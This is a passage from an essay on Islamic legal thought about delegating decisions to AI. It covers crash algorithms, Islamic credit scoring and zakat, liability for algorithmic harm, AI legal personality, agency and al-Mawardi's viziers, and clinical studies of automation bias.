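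Decision support doesn't help here, because there is no time for a person to decide. The response is therefore delegated to the car in every crash, even though people wrote the rule it follows.

Elmahjub and Qadir (2023), in *How to program autonomous vehicle (AV) crash algorithms*, use maslaha (public benefit) to assess rules for how self-driving cars should act in a crash. They find that classical jurists held two views on preserving life, one similar to deontology, which puts duties first, and the other similar to consequentialism, which judges by results. In a car version of the standard trolley problem, five people have stepped into the road and the car cannot stop in time. If it stays in its lane, it will kill all five, and if it swerves, it will kill one person standing on the pavement.

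A jurist who judges by results would have the car swerve, since one death is a smaller harm than five. Al-Ghazali's boat example suggests that it should not swerve, because he would not let the passengers kill one person even though that person would have drowned anyway. The case for sparing the pedestrian on the pavement is stronger, since she is safe unless the car turns towards her. On this view, the car should brake as hard as it can and stay in its lane.

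The results-based jurist has a good reply if the rule is fixed in advance. Suppose the six people must choose a rule before they know where each will stand. Each has a five in six chance of dying if the car stays in its lane and a one in six chance if it swerves. All six would have reason to choose swerving, so the rule seems to benefit everyone, whereas al-Ghazali's passengers already know that one of them will lose.

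But the six chances are equal only if people are equally likely to be in either place. Someone who always keeps to the pavement would bear more of the risk under the swerving rule and get less of its protection. Al-Ghazali also required certainty before anyone could kill for the sake of others. A car's sensors might mistake five shadows for five people, and the car would then kill a pedestrian without saving anyone. A manufacturer could reasonably begin with a rule against swerving into bystanders and reconsider it if evidence showed that the sensors almost never made such mistakes.

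The news site Zawya introduces an interview about Islam and algorithms with Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, an AI expert, with a different case. A car on a wet road has to swerve, either left towards an old woman or right towards a child. The rule against swerving is useless here, and counting lives does not help either. If the programmer instead counts the years each person has left, the car hits the old woman.

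A jurist who reasons from duties would object that her life has the same protection as the child's. The programmer could avoid ranking them by programming the car to take whichever path allowed it to brake longest. The car would sometimes kill the child under that rule, but it would not hit anyone because of their age. The rule also avoids the lottery that al-Ghazali rejected, because road conditions would determine the path rather than a draw.

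These cases are rare, and the two views agree on much of what a crash algorithm should do. It should hit a parked car to avoid a person, because life ranks above property, and it should ignore whether a pedestrian looks rich. Neither view gives the passenger a reason to take the wheel at the last moment if the car would do less harm. Both can therefore permit delegating crash decisions to the car, provided that people settle the rule beforehand and the car is at least as safe as the drivers it replaces.

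### Islamic finance and zakat

Islamic banks already use algorithms to assess ordinary customers. *Bias Algoritma AI dalam Penilaian Kredit di Institusi Kewangan Islam* (Abdul Aziz and Zulkepli, 2025) discusses credit assessment, which has long been difficult for people who have never borrowed. A conventional score relies on past repayments, income and debts. An AI system can also use online purchases, phone use, location and social media, so a new trader or a villager with no credit history can still have a credit profile.

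Abdul Aziz and Zulkepli cite a study of ALAMI, an Indonesian financing platform, that reported a 32% rise in approvals for entrepreneurs from the lower-income B40 group. Another study they cite compared six models on 688 personal loans in Tunisia and found machine learning more accurate than traditional statistics. The Tunisian result is more useful for an argument from maslaha (public benefit), because more approvals help the poor only if they can afford the repayments. A trader who takes on too much debt and loses her stock is worse off than one the bank turned away. But a model can be accurate overall because it judges salaried workers well, even if it judges traders poorly.

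Abdul Aziz and Zulkepli recognise the second danger. A model trained on past lending can repeat past discrimination, and one designed for profit may neglect fairness. They want banks to apply four standards from the Qur'an at every stage of design and use: justice, transparency, trust and the pursuit of public interest. A bank could apply these standards to a score that a loan officer considers or to a program that approves loans by itself. The standards address how the system works more than who makes the final decision.

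In *A Shariah Analysis on Artificial Intelligence*, Zulkepli, Muneem and colleagues permit AI in Islamic finance as a "supportive tool", on condition that the bank reduces algorithmic bias, obtains valid consent for personal data and protects privacy. They also consider automated trading, in which a program sells assets or rebalances a portfolio with no human involvement. They hold that a person or a company remains responsible for these transactions because AI lacks legal capacity. This addresses the worry that nobody would be accountable for the transactions, but it doesn't by itself make them lawful, since people are responsible for unlawful acts too.

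The condition about consent is hard to satisfy. If the only bank in town will finance a shop only in exchange for the owner's phone records, her agreement is not entirely free. The bank could remedy this by also offering her a slower assessment by a loan officer who doesn't use such data. It could then use these assessments to check the program.

Zulkepli, Harun and colleagues, like ‘Ayyad, treat AI as a means (*wasila*). They say it can serve purposes that include the circulation of wealth, transparent management and justice, which they describe as specific to finance. They discuss robo-advisers such as Wahed Invest, which limit a customer's portfolio to investments that comply with Islamic law and adjust it as markets change. For religious rulings on financial products, they would let AI search texts and check for inconsistencies under scholars' oversight.

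Delegating decisions to a machine is probably easiest to defend in robo-advice, where the customer risks her own money, chooses the level of risk and can close the account. When a scoring program turns down a small trader's application, the trader has chosen none of this. An argument for letting a machine manage a willing investor's savings therefore doesn't automatically justify letting it refuse someone else's application.

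Zulkepli, Harun and colleagues also report the concern that AI's unpredictability could introduce *gharar*, a degree of uncertainty that Islamic law forbids in contracts. They mention *murabaha*, in which a bank buys something and resells it to the customer at an agreed markup, and *ijara*, a lease. Whether the concern is justified depends on where the unpredictability lies. If a program decides whether to offer a woman a car at a fixed price, she may not be able to predict the decision, but the contract she signs is clear. If the program can change her rent halfway through a lease by a method nobody can explain, the uncertainty is in the contract. Banks could avoid most of the problem by letting programs choose terms only before the contract is signed.

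*Zakat*, the alms that Muslims with enough wealth must pay, has much firmer limits. Zulkepli, Harun and colleagues suggest that AI can improve its distribution through "predictive targeting and impact analysis". Qur'an 9:60 lists eight kinds of recipients, including the poor, debtors and stranded travellers. An agency may look for the best way to reach them, but on the majority view it cannot add a ninth kind, even if a model predicts good results.

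Ranking applicants by impact could also exclude people the verse includes. A program that favours applicants who are likely to become self-supporting would send money to a young mechanic who needs tools and put a disabled widow last, although both are poor. When funds are short, an agency has to choose among eligible people, and it can legitimately consider whether aid would permanently end the mechanic's need for zakat. But the widow's claim does not depend on her prospects, so impact should not be the only criterion.

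A zakat agency could get much of the benefit by delegating only some decisions to a program. The program could search public records for poor households that have never applied, approve the clear cases automatically and send every proposed refusal to a caseworker. A wrong approval costs the fund some money, whereas a wrong refusal may leave a family without food. The difference in harm is smaller for credit, because an unaffordable loan harms the borrower as well as the bank. A bank therefore has reason to check some approvals too.

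### Who may declare a public benefit

A bank that profits from a credit program has a conflict of interest in judging whether the program serves the public. Under the classical theory, jurists make this judgment, since they know which benefits the texts recognise and which they reject. In a resolution on Islamic financial institutions, the Academy likewise described its own resolutions as a "supreme Sharī‘ah reference" for its member states and for Muslim communities worldwide. It called on the institutions' Shari'a boards to follow them and told managers not to compromise the boards' independence.

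A Shari'a board can determine that financing poor traders is a benefit, but it needs a statistician to find out whether the program refuses those who would have repaid. The board could make its approval depend on that evidence, but it would then need to understand the evidence well enough to recognize when the bank's figures were misleading.

If one manufacturer's cars swerve and another's stay in their lane, only a government can impose a single rule on both; jurists lack that power. Islamic law accepts that rulers make such decisions, subject to the maxim that their authority over the people depends on the people's benefit (maslaha). The Mecelle, the nineteenth-century Ottoman civil code, included this maxim as Article 58. The maxim also limits the state. A minister who buys a sentencing program because a cousin sells it cannot claim obedience on the ground of maslaha.

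But the state usually judges whether it has met this standard. A government that uses AI to read everyone's messages can cite the Academy's fifth condition and say it is protecting national security, while a citizen can cite the fourth and reply that the government is violating private rights. The resolution does not rank the two conditions, so someone has to weigh them, and a court or council that depends on the government may find it hard to rule for the citizen.

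Jurists and states are also less separate than the theory suggests. The Academy belongs to an organisation of governments, and it met in Doha under the patronage of Qatar's prime minister. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported that its next session opened in Putrajaya, Malaysia, on December 1, 2026. According to the Egyptian newspaper Youm7, ‘Ayyad, Egypt's Grand Mufti and a state appointee, took part in the committees that drafted its resolutions. Official jurists can reason independently, but when they declare a government's program beneficial, the public has good reason to ask for the evidence.

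The people a program affects, such as a trader whose bank refused her or a widow whose zakat stopped, often have evidence of its outcomes first. The Academy's first condition covers an AI system's outcomes as well as its purpose, so a system can lose its permission after it goes into use. Whoever declares the benefit therefore has to keep collecting complaints and results, and be prepared to withdraw the declaration.

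## Who is liable in Islamic law when an algorithm causes harm

Withdrawing a harmful algorithm protects future users but does not compensate the people it has already harmed. In Islamic law, their claim to compensation depends on *daman*, the liability to make good a loss. Almazrouei, Samudin and colleagues (2026), in *The Legal Nature of Artificial Intelligence and Related Sharia Rulings*, cite a hadith that shows daman in its simplest form. One of the Prophet's wives sent him a bowl of food, and another wife, 'A'isha, struck the bowl and spilled it. The Prophet ruled "food for food and a vessel for a vessel", without mentioning 'A'isha's motive.

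Many losses are harder to make good than that of a bowl. Ashaari, Subri and colleagues (2026), in *Kerangka Fiqh bagi Kecerdasan Buatan dalam Islam*, count breaches of privacy and lost data among the harms AI can cause. If a hospital's software leaks a patient's secret, nobody can make it secret again.

Jurists separate daman, the duty to compensate for a loss, from sin. A bank that tests its software carefully and still debits the wrong account owes the customer her money but has not sinned. A software company that conceals a dangerous fault has sinned even if no harm results, although in that case it owes no compensation.

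This separation helps people harmed by algorithms because they do not have to prove that anyone meant to harm them, though they still have to show whose act caused the loss.

### Direct and indirect causers

AbuTaleb and colleagues give three rules for deciding who pays:

1. The direct causer (*mubashir*) pays for the harm he does, even if his act was not itself forbidden.
2. The indirect causer (*mutasabbib*) pays only if his act was impermissible and its connection with the harm is firmly established.
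3. When both are involved, the direct causer normally pays, unless the harm cannot reasonably be traced to him.

The Mecelle illustrates the third rule with a well that someone digs in a public road. If a second person drives a neighbour's animal into the well, the second person pays for it. If the animal wanders in by itself, the digger pays, provided he had no permission to dig there.

According to AbuTaleb and colleagues, an AI system cannot be either kind of causer because both categories apply only to a mukallaf, a person bound by God's commands. So when a program comes between a human act and a loss, a jurist has to look for the nearest responsible person.

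A hadith on medicine adds a test of competence. It makes anyone who practises medicine without being known as a practitioner liable for the harm he does to a patient. Some scholars think its chain of transmission is incomplete, but the prominent modern hadith scholars al-Albani and al-Arna'ut judged it sound enough to use, and many jurists accept it as a basis for rulings. AbuTaleb and colleagues compare developers of generative AI to doctors, since people entrust their well-being to both. They conclude that developers must anticipate risks, build in safeguards and compensate people for foreseeable harm.

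The comparison is useful, but it is harder to tell who counts as a known practitioner in software than in medicine, where patients can ask about a surgeon's training. A company can sell a medical chatbot or a credit model without belonging to any profession that could vouch for it.

### An invented case: the bank and the deposit

The following case is invented. Suhaila, a self-employed caterer in Malaysia, agrees to buy a flat and pays the seller a deposit of 50,000 ringgit. She will lose the deposit if she cannot complete the purchase by the end of the month. She applies to an Islamic bank, which uses a credit model that it bought from a vendor. The model mistakes her seasonal income for a sign that she will default, and it recommends refusal, although she qualifies under the bank's own criteria. An officer approves the refusal without opening her file. She cannot find other finance in time,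 and the seller keeps the deposit. (Many classical jurists would not have let him keep it, but suppose that the contract and the local courts do.)

The officer is the obvious candidate for direct causer, since the refusal took effect when he approved it. Under the maxim that Almazrouei and colleagues cite, "the direct actor is liable even without intent", he would then have to pay even though he wished Suhaila no harm.

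However, he withheld finance rather than taking her money, and she lost the deposit through a separate contract with the seller. A jurist could reasonably call him an indirect causer. Suhaila would then have to show that he did something impermissible. Approving a file unread probably qualifies, because the bank employed him to judge it. She would also have to show that this failure led to her loss. Reading the file would have saved her deposit if it contained three years of steady accounts, but might have changed nothing if it showed him only a score he could not check.

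Unlike the officer, the bank can argue that nobody has a general right to its money. A bank may turn down a sound applicant because it has already financed enough flats that year. Suhaila's claim is much stronger if the bank promised to finance everyone who met its criteria, or encouraged her to pay the deposit by telling her that approval was a formality.

If she overcomes that defence, the bank is the best party to pursue. It acts only through people like the officer, so a court could treat his approval as the bank's. Zulkepli, Muneem and colleagues accept that a legal entity, as well as a human being, can be responsible for an automated transaction. Almazrouei and colleagues place responsibility on those who operate a system, supervise it or fail to monitor it, and the bank did all three. They also cite the maxim that liability accompanies benefit. The bank saved money by having one officer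 approve hundreds of files, so it should bear the cost when that arrangement goes wrong.

The vendor is an indirect causer at most. Selling a credit model is lawful, so the vendor's liability depends on how it built and sold the model. If its tests showed that the model misjudged self-employed people and it told the bank otherwise, it did something impermissible. If it had no experience of credit and never tested the model on such people, it resembles the unqualified physician. If it tested the model properly and disclosed a small rate of error, it probably owes nothing. The Mecelle states the rule more narrowly than AbuTaleb and colleagues do, holding indirect causers liable only when they act intentionally, so a merely careless vendor might also owe nothing under its wording.

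Oddly, under the third rule a careless officer protects the vendor, because his approval comes between the model and the loss, like the person who drove the animal into the well. If he had read the file carefully and the model's convincing but false explanation had misled him, the harm would be easier to trace to the vendor. If the bank had let the model refuse people automatically, there would be no officer to blame, and the nearest human act would be the bank's decision to use the model. A bank could therefore be tempted to keep an officer mainly to take the blame.

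The rules also do not settle how to divide the 50,000 ringgit. Ashaari and colleagues note that jurists debate when the direct act takes priority, when the indirect act does, and when both count. For AI, they would divide responsibility among developers, owners, operators and users according to each one's control, role and benefit. These criteria can conflict, since the vendor controlled the model's design while the bank controlled its use and probably gained more from it. Two fair judges could accept all three criteria and still order the vendor to pay very different sums.

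*Determining Legal Status and Liability of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence System* (Saparwadi, Priyono and Setyowati, 2026) suggests two ways around this. The paper is about contracts that software negotiates and carries out, but both would work for the bank. The first is *kafala*, a guarantee, under which the vendor could promise in advance to cover losses from faults in its model. The second is a common fund for cases where nobody can work out who was at fault. Suhaila could collect her 50,000 ringgit from the fund without first proving whether the vendor or the bank had made the mistake. This would help her more than a perfect theory of causation, although the fund's members would need a reason to stay careful, such as higher contributions after each claim.

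### Comparing AI with animals, children and slaves

Jurists often extend old rulings to new cases by analogy, and classical law has many rulings on harm done by beings that cannot be held responsible. AbuTaleb and colleagues reject two such analogies for AI, one with a child who accidentally breaks something in a shop and the other with a trained dog that does unexpected harm. They argue that designers can constrain an AI system by adding guardrails, setting how certain it must be before it acts, checking its output or requiring a person's approval. In their view, harm generally arises because a company releases an immature system into a high-risk setting for speed or profit, not because the company could not control it.

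The difference is partly a matter of degree. A dog's owner can restrain it with a lead and a muzzle, but the developer of a large model cannot list everything it might do. AbuTaleb and colleagues themselves tell jurists to consider whether a system can produce results that its programmer did not intend and could not foresee. Their argument is strongest for a fault like the one in Suhaila's case, which the vendor could have found by testing the model on a few hundred caterers and taxi drivers.

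Saparwadi and colleagues accept the comparison between AI systems and animals. An animal cannot be accountable, so its owner pays for the damage it does, particularly if the damage happens at night or the owner has been negligent. They call an AI system a "digital animal" that someone has released online, and they hold its owner or user responsible.

In one hadith, a camel belonging to al-Bara' ibn 'Azib ruined a garden. The Prophet ruled that people must guard their gardens by day and that livestock owners must pay for what their animals damage at night. Sitiris and Busari (2024), in *The Legal Capacity (Al-Ahliyyah) of Artificial Intelligence from an Islamic Jurisprudential Perspective*, explain the ruling by local custom. People worked in their gardens during the day and penned their animals at night, so each side was responsible for the hours when it normally kept watch. Sitiris and Busari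 infer that liability for AI should also change as customs change.

If banks normally test a vendor's model on their own customers, a bank that skips the test is like the owner who leaves his camel loose at night. If vendors normally monitor their models after selling them, the vendor has the duty to keep watch. But a new industry may have no settled custom, and powerful companies can create one that suits them.

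The hadith can also excuse an owner, since al-Bara' would have owed nothing if his camel had done the damage by day. A developer might similarly argue that users should have protected themselves. Another report, which Almazrouei and colleagues cite, leaves less room for that excuse because it makes anyone who stops an animal in a public road or market liable for what it strikes with its legs. Its chain is disputed, although jurists apply its meaning. The report fits the complaint of AbuTaleb and colleagues quite well, because the owner's mistake was to put the animal where people could not easily avoid it. The law on animals can therefore support their conclusion even though they reject the comparison.

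The comparison with children is weaker. Sitiris and Busari ask whether a guardian could stand in for an AI system as he does for a minor, and say that a guardian may have to pay for damage a child does. Under the Mecelle, however, the money comes from the child's own property. If the child has none, the injured person must wait until the child does, and the guardian owes nothing. A model has no property and never will, so under that rule Suhaila would never be compensated.

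Sitiris and Busari find a better precedent in *hajr*, a legal restriction on what a person may do. Hanafi jurists allowed it against three kinds of adult to protect the public: a reckless mufti, an ignorant physician and a bankrupt contractor who takes money for a service he cannot provide. Sitiris and Busari suggest that similar restrictions could apply to AI. The precedent is valuable because it lets the authorities act before anyone is hurt, whereas daman only repairs the damage. A regulator could restrict a company that sells a bad model without having to decide whether the model resembles a person.

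Saparwadi and colleagues prefer a more uncomfortable comparison, between an AI system and a slave whose master had permitted him to trade. In their account, the slave could make binding sales, but his debts fell on the master. An AI system likewise acts within limits that someone else sets, so they treat it as an agent under a restricted *wakala*, the contract by which one person authorises another to act for him. Classical law requires an agent to have reason. They reply that this requirement is meant to ensure the agent can do the job, and that a well-programmed system often does it better than a person.

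They class this as a weak analogy because the slave was a human being who could reason, and the law restricted him because he was not free, while an AI system has no reason in the sense that Islamic law requires. They therefore make the human's liability stricter than the master's. A slave who exceeded his permission could owe the debt himself and pay it after he was freed, but a program cannot, so its user must pay even for harm caused by bugs and mistaken predictions.

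Elsewhere in the article, though, they say the user may escape liability if the system behaves unforeseeably and breaks the limits in its code. Suhaila's bank would rely on that passage, and she would rely on the stricter one. The stricter passage fits their reasoning better, because if the user were excused, she could seek compensation only from a program, which has no money.

### Could an AI system owe the money itself?

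Some writers would give AI systems legal personality so that a system could itself owe compensation. The debate is about legal capacity (*ahliyya*), mainly the capacity to have rights and obligations, which does not require a working mind. Sitiris and Busari note that even a child in the womb can inherit property.

Supporters point out that Islamic law also recognises bodies that have no mind. An endowment (*waqf*), the public treasury (*bayt al-mal*) and a company all hold property and owe debts separately from the people who run them. A mosque's endowment, for example, can own a row of shops and owe a plumber for repairing the roof. Supporters argue that the law could treat software that makes contracts in the same way.

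Sitiris and Busari find that an AI system lacks the traits of a natural person but could have a limited artificial legal personality, partly because Islamic law permits what it does not forbid. They would still make the owner or operator pay for the harm the system does, as an employer pays for an employee's mistakes.

That condition protects people like Suhaila, but it also removes most of the reason for giving the system legal personality. If the owner pays anyway, the system's legal status adds nothing to her claim. The status would help her if the system had its own money. If the law required every credit model to hold a fund of 10,000 ringgit, she could claim that sum quickly. But if liability stopped there, she would still have lost 40,000. Compulsory insurance could pay her just as quickly without making the model a legal person.

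Ashaari and colleagues reviewed the 33 papers on AI that scholars wrote for the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's 2025 session. Most of those scholars refused to recognise AI as a legal subject because it lacks legal capacity. Ashaari and colleagues add that a company is different because it has human representatives and a structure of responsibility, while an AI system remains a technical product that depends on people throughout.

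A supporter could answer that the law can create such a structure, just as an endowment has a trustee to manage it. This is a fair reply, but it weakens the supporter's case, because a human trustee who has to supervise the system, hold its money and appear for it in court is the obvious person to hold responsible.

Saparwadi and colleagues add two objections. The weaker is that an AI person would have rights to worship, vote and go to school. An endowment has none of these rights but can still own shops. The stronger objection is that people could use an AI's legal personality to escape their own responsibility. A vendor could put each risky model into its own legal shell with almost no assets, so an injured customer who won her case could not collect compensation. Saparwadi and colleagues leave room for a different answer if AI ever proves to have consciousness equal to human reason, but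 Suhaila still could not collect compensation from a conscious model with no money.

Most of the papers opposed legal personality for AI, but the International Islamic Fiqh Academy did not reject it in the resolution that made AI permissible by default. The Academy recommended a study of the question instead, and did not appear to have published one by early December 2026. The papers suggest that it may also oppose legal personality, but they are advice from individual scholars and do not commit the Academy's council.

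### When members cannot tell who decided

Even if the law holds a person or company liable, the injured party may be unable to find out which one. *When Algorithms Govern Solidarity* (Kharisma, Nofrianto and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in *takaful*, or Islamic insurance. Members pay into a common fund, managed by an operator, that compensates those who suffer a loss. Because the scheme rests on mutual help (*ta'awun*), Kharisma and colleagues regard it as a moral as well as a financial institution.

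They argue that AI displaces moral agency when it takes over decisions about who may join, what each member pays and which claims succeed. The software then makes the decisions but cannot be held responsible for them. If an opaque model rejects a claim for a flooded kitchen, the developer can blame the operator's data, the operator can blame the model, and the scheme's religious advisers can say they approved only the contract. The member may have a good case under the rules on direct and indirect causers but no evidence to support it.

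Kharisma and colleagues also describe a harm that daman hardly covers. A model that predicts losses accurately may set contributions so high for people in a flood-prone village that they leave the scheme. They have lost no property, and perhaps nobody made a mistake, yet the people who most needed mutual help no longer have it. The operator can reply that the fund belongs to all the members and that ignoring risk could empty it. How much to pay for neighbours' floods is a choice about solidarity, which can't be settled by prediction, so the members could agree among themselves how much they are willing to pay.

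To keep responsibility with people, Kharisma and colleagues want operators to use models that can explain their decisions, audit them for unfairness, protect members' data, and have religious scholars oversee the algorithms as well as the contracts. They also require a human in the decision process and a clear record of who is responsible. An explanation would have revealed the mistake about Suhaila's seasonal income, and an audit might have found it before she applied.

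Requiring a human in the process is less reassuring, because her bank already had one. Kharisma and colleagues say that oversight must be genuine, but they do not explain how a regulator could tell whether it is. A regulator could measure how long officers spend on each file and how often they overrule the model. It could then question an officer who, for example, agreed with the model 4,000 times in a row at six seconds a file.

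Kharisma and colleagues argue from principle and did not study any system that takaful operators use, so it remains unclear how often software has displaced human judgment in takaful. Their call for a record of who is responsible is still sensible and easy to follow. An operator could print an officer's name on every refusal so that a member whose claim failed would know whom to complain about, although that officer might never have read the claim.

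## Whether a person must make a decision in order to answer for it

Muslim writers on AI often conflate two claims. The first is that a human being must always answer for a consequential decision, and the second is that a human being must always make it. Zulkepli and colleagues rely on the first when they leave responsibility for automated trades with people and companies. *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas*, from the Malaysian university UMK, makes the second claim about religious rulings, stating that AI must "never assume the authoritative function of a mufti".

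An invented example shows that making a decision and answering for it can be separate. A city's transport office uses a program that reads driving records and passengers' complaints to find dangerous taxi drivers. Suppose the program suspends licences by itself, but the director who installed it hears every complaint about a suspension in person and compensates anyone wrongly suspended. The director then answers for suspensions that no human decided on. Now suppose instead that an official reads every file and decides whether to suspend the driver, but the law protects her and the office from any complaint about the decision. In that case nobody answers for it, at least on earth.

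### Acting through someone else

Islamic law has long held people accountable for things they did not decide. The owner of the camel that ruined a garden at night had to pay, although he never chose to cause the damage. Under *wakala*, the contract of agency, a person can even be bound by the choices an agent makes for him. Itani's *What Are the Conditions for a Valid Agency (Wakala) in Islam?* gives the example of authorising someone to buy a car of a certain kind at a set price. The agent picks the car, but it belongs to the person who authorised him.

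Itani requires an agent to be of sound mind and either of age or discerning. Hanafi jurists let a child who understands buying and selling act as an agent before puberty, with the rights under the contract going to the adult who appointed him. That child is not mukallaf, so not being mukallaf cannot by itself disqualify an AI system as an agent, and if anything disqualifies it, it is the lack of understanding.

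Harman, Zainal and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence as a Digital Wakil* that scholars generally accept that AI can do an agent's work but deny that it has the legal capacity to be an agent. They therefore treat it as a smart tool working for an institution, and want humans to supervise it, religious scholars to audit it regularly, and its tasks to require as little interpretation as possible.

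Saparwadi and colleagues think the law requires reason only to ensure that the agent can do the job. But an agent's capacity also matters when he exceeds his instructions. If a man tells his agent to buy a house for no more than 10,000 and the agent agrees to pay 12,000, Hanafi jurists hold that the house belongs to the agent, who must find the money. A program cannot own the house or pay for it, so if it overspends, either its user must accept a purchase he forbade or the seller must undo the sale. Wakala is therefore a better model for software with a spending cap it cannot break than for software that has only been told to be careful.

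Calling the program a tool avoids the problem, since a person who uses a tool acts for himself. Classical jurists had a similar category, the messenger, who conveys someone else's words and takes on no rights or duties under the contract. But a messenger conveys a decision that somebody has already made, and there is no decision about a driver until the transport office's program picks one.

### The two viziers

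The jurist al-Mawardi (died 1058) similarly distinguished two kinds of vizier, or minister. A vizier of delegation runs the ruler's affairs on his own judgment (*ijtihad* in the Arabic text, *al-Ahkam al-sultaniyyat*). A vizier of execution carries out the ruler's orders, announces his appointments and brings him news. An English translation of the chapter appeared online in 2014, beginning with *The Appointment of Wazirs (1/3)*.

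Al-Mawardi defends delegation partly by citing the Qur'an, where Moses asks God to let his brother Aaron share his task. He also argues that a ruler cannot manage everything in person and will make fewer mistakes with a vizier's help. A supporter of algorithms could borrow both practical arguments. The transport office cannot read 60,000 driving records, and a program may notice a pattern that a tired official would miss.

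A ruler who delegates remains accountable. *The Appointment of Wazirs (2/3)*, by al-Mawardi, requires the vizier to report what he has done and the ruler to inspect it, so that the ruler can endorse what is correct and stop what is not. The ruler must therefore answer for decisions without having to make each one himself. IslamQA (2014) likewise condemns delegation without supervision. It says that a ruler should not leave matters to others because he is busy with pleasure, or even with worship, since a deputy who seems trustworthy may betray him, and it cites God's command to David in Qur'an 38:26 to judge in truth.

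However, al-Mawardi asks more of a deputy who has more discretion. According to *The Appointment of Wazirs (3/3)*, a vizier of delegation must be free, Muslim, and knowledgeable about the law, war and the land tax. A vizier of execution needs none of this, but he must be trustworthy, truthful, free from greed and grudges, and hard to confuse, and he must have a good memory. If he takes part in decisions, he also needs experience.

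A program that suspends every driver whose insurance has lapsed resembles the vizier of execution, because it applies a rule the office wrote and has an excellent memory. A program that predicts who is dangerous, using weights that no official chose, has something closer to the discretion of a vizier of delegation. Al-Mawardi's conditions would bar it from that post, however much law it knew. But few modern governments, including Muslim ones, apply all his conditions, and he also barred women from being viziers of execution. Anyone who has dropped some of the conditions needs a reason to keep the ones that exclude machines. The requirement of legal knowledge has an obvious purpose, which a very capable program might serve.

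Another of al-Mawardi's rules supports the other side. The ruler may replace a governor whom his vizier appointed, but he may not undo a judgment that the vizier has properly carried out, or take back property duly handed over, so inspecting these decisions afterwards is too late. Some mistakes are also irreversible. Although the city can return a taxi licence next week, no court can return the two years that a wrongly sentenced prisoner has served. When a decision is irreversible, a person has to inspect the case before the decision takes effect, which comes close to making it.

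### The case for deciding in person

Defenders of the decision claim can argue from intention. Rehman and Khalid, who rely on the hadith about intentions, hold that AI "cannot inherit moral authority". When the program suspends a driver called Karim, nobody intends anything about him, and the director intended only to make the roads safer.

But general intentions count too. A woman who pays for a village well intends to help people she will never meet, and Muslims believe that God rewards her for it. The director can likewise answer for a general intention, and for any indifference to the mistakes he knew the program would make. Karim has still lost something, since nobody gave him any thought, but it doesn't follow that there is nobody for God to judge.

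The argument becomes stronger as instructions become vaguer. Rehman and Khalid point out that because AI agents plan and carry out many steps with little prompting, the moral question shifts from single outputs to whole delegated processes. A director who approves a written rule on lapsed insurance has intended each suspension under it, at least in outline. If he only tells an agent to keep the roads safe, he has hardly intended what happens to Karim.

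A second argument comes from the command to judge fairly in Qur'an 4:58. An opponent can object that the verse regulates how people judge but does not require them to do all the judging, since a ruler who appoints judges does not break it by staying out of court. A good answer is that the verse also commands the judges he appoints, whereas it cannot command a program. If a program decides a case alone, the only people still under the command are those who set it up, and they know nothing about the defendant.

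This is probably the best textual argument for the decision claim, though it is an inference from a verse about something else. The argument is also limited, because "judging between people" describes a trial or a dispute much better than it describes a blood test or a car's response to a crash. A decision claim without exceptions would forbid self-driving cars, however many lives they saved.

The person affected by a decision also needs reasons for it. AbuTaleb and colleagues' idea of accountable authorship concerns the scholar who must give those reasons, while *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) concerns the person who needs them. It argues that debates about oversight concentrate on whether the judge or caseworker exercises sound judgment, when the central question is whether the person subject to the decision can understand it, question it and help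 reshape it. If Karim wants to explain that all six complaints came from one passenger with a grudge, he needs somebody who can change their mind.

He doesn't necessarily need that person before the suspension. A prompt hearing afterwards, with an official who could restore his licence, might be enough if he can afford to lose a few days' earnings. If the reason is lapsed insurance, a printed notice gives him the full explanation. The decision claim is most convincing for discretionary judgments about an individual that nobody can later undo, such as criminal sentencing. Most of what governments automate does not fit that description.

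### Whether people judge what they approve

The decision claim also depends on the assumption that a person put in charge will use their own judgment. Researchers call undue reliance on a machine's output *automation bias*, and several recent trials have measured it in doctors.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the most relevant trial, which ran in Pakistan from June 20 to August 15, 2025. All 44 participating doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Three physicians marked the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was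 in.

Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given recommendations with the planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

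The averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the recommendations in the flawed group were sound. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the gap on the other three was nearer 28 points. But both groups had AI, so the trial does not show that doctors would do better without it. A tool that was wrong half the time would also be much worse than most hospitals would accept, and ChatGPT-4o is now an old model. The trial does show that training, spare time and freedom to ignore the AI did not reliably protect the doctors' judgment. They had over twelve minutes per case, more than most offices allow.

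A Spanish experiment had a useful extra control. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 family doctors conduct 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, with or without suggestions from an AI assistant. With the assistant, the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations, up from 62.3%. (One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant, and the unassisted doctors could not look anything up.)

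The assistant also ran during the unassisted consultations, hidden from the doctors. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. Some cases lead people and machines to the same error, so agreeing with a wrong suggestion is weak evidence that a person deferred to it. The 17-point difference suggests some deference, although it could be due to chance.

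Feedback may not correct the habit. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians an AI system that wrongly sorted fictitious patients into those who were very sensitive to a treatment and those who were not. The physicians then treated the patients and could have learned from the results that the two groups did not differ, but they struggled to do so. This matters for any defence of oversight that relies on officials discovering a program's faults through experience.

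Some groups defer to AI more than others. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported trusting these less on average. The paper contrasts them with 223 dermatologists in a 2025 study, who relied fairly little on AI and followed correct advice more than incorrect advice.

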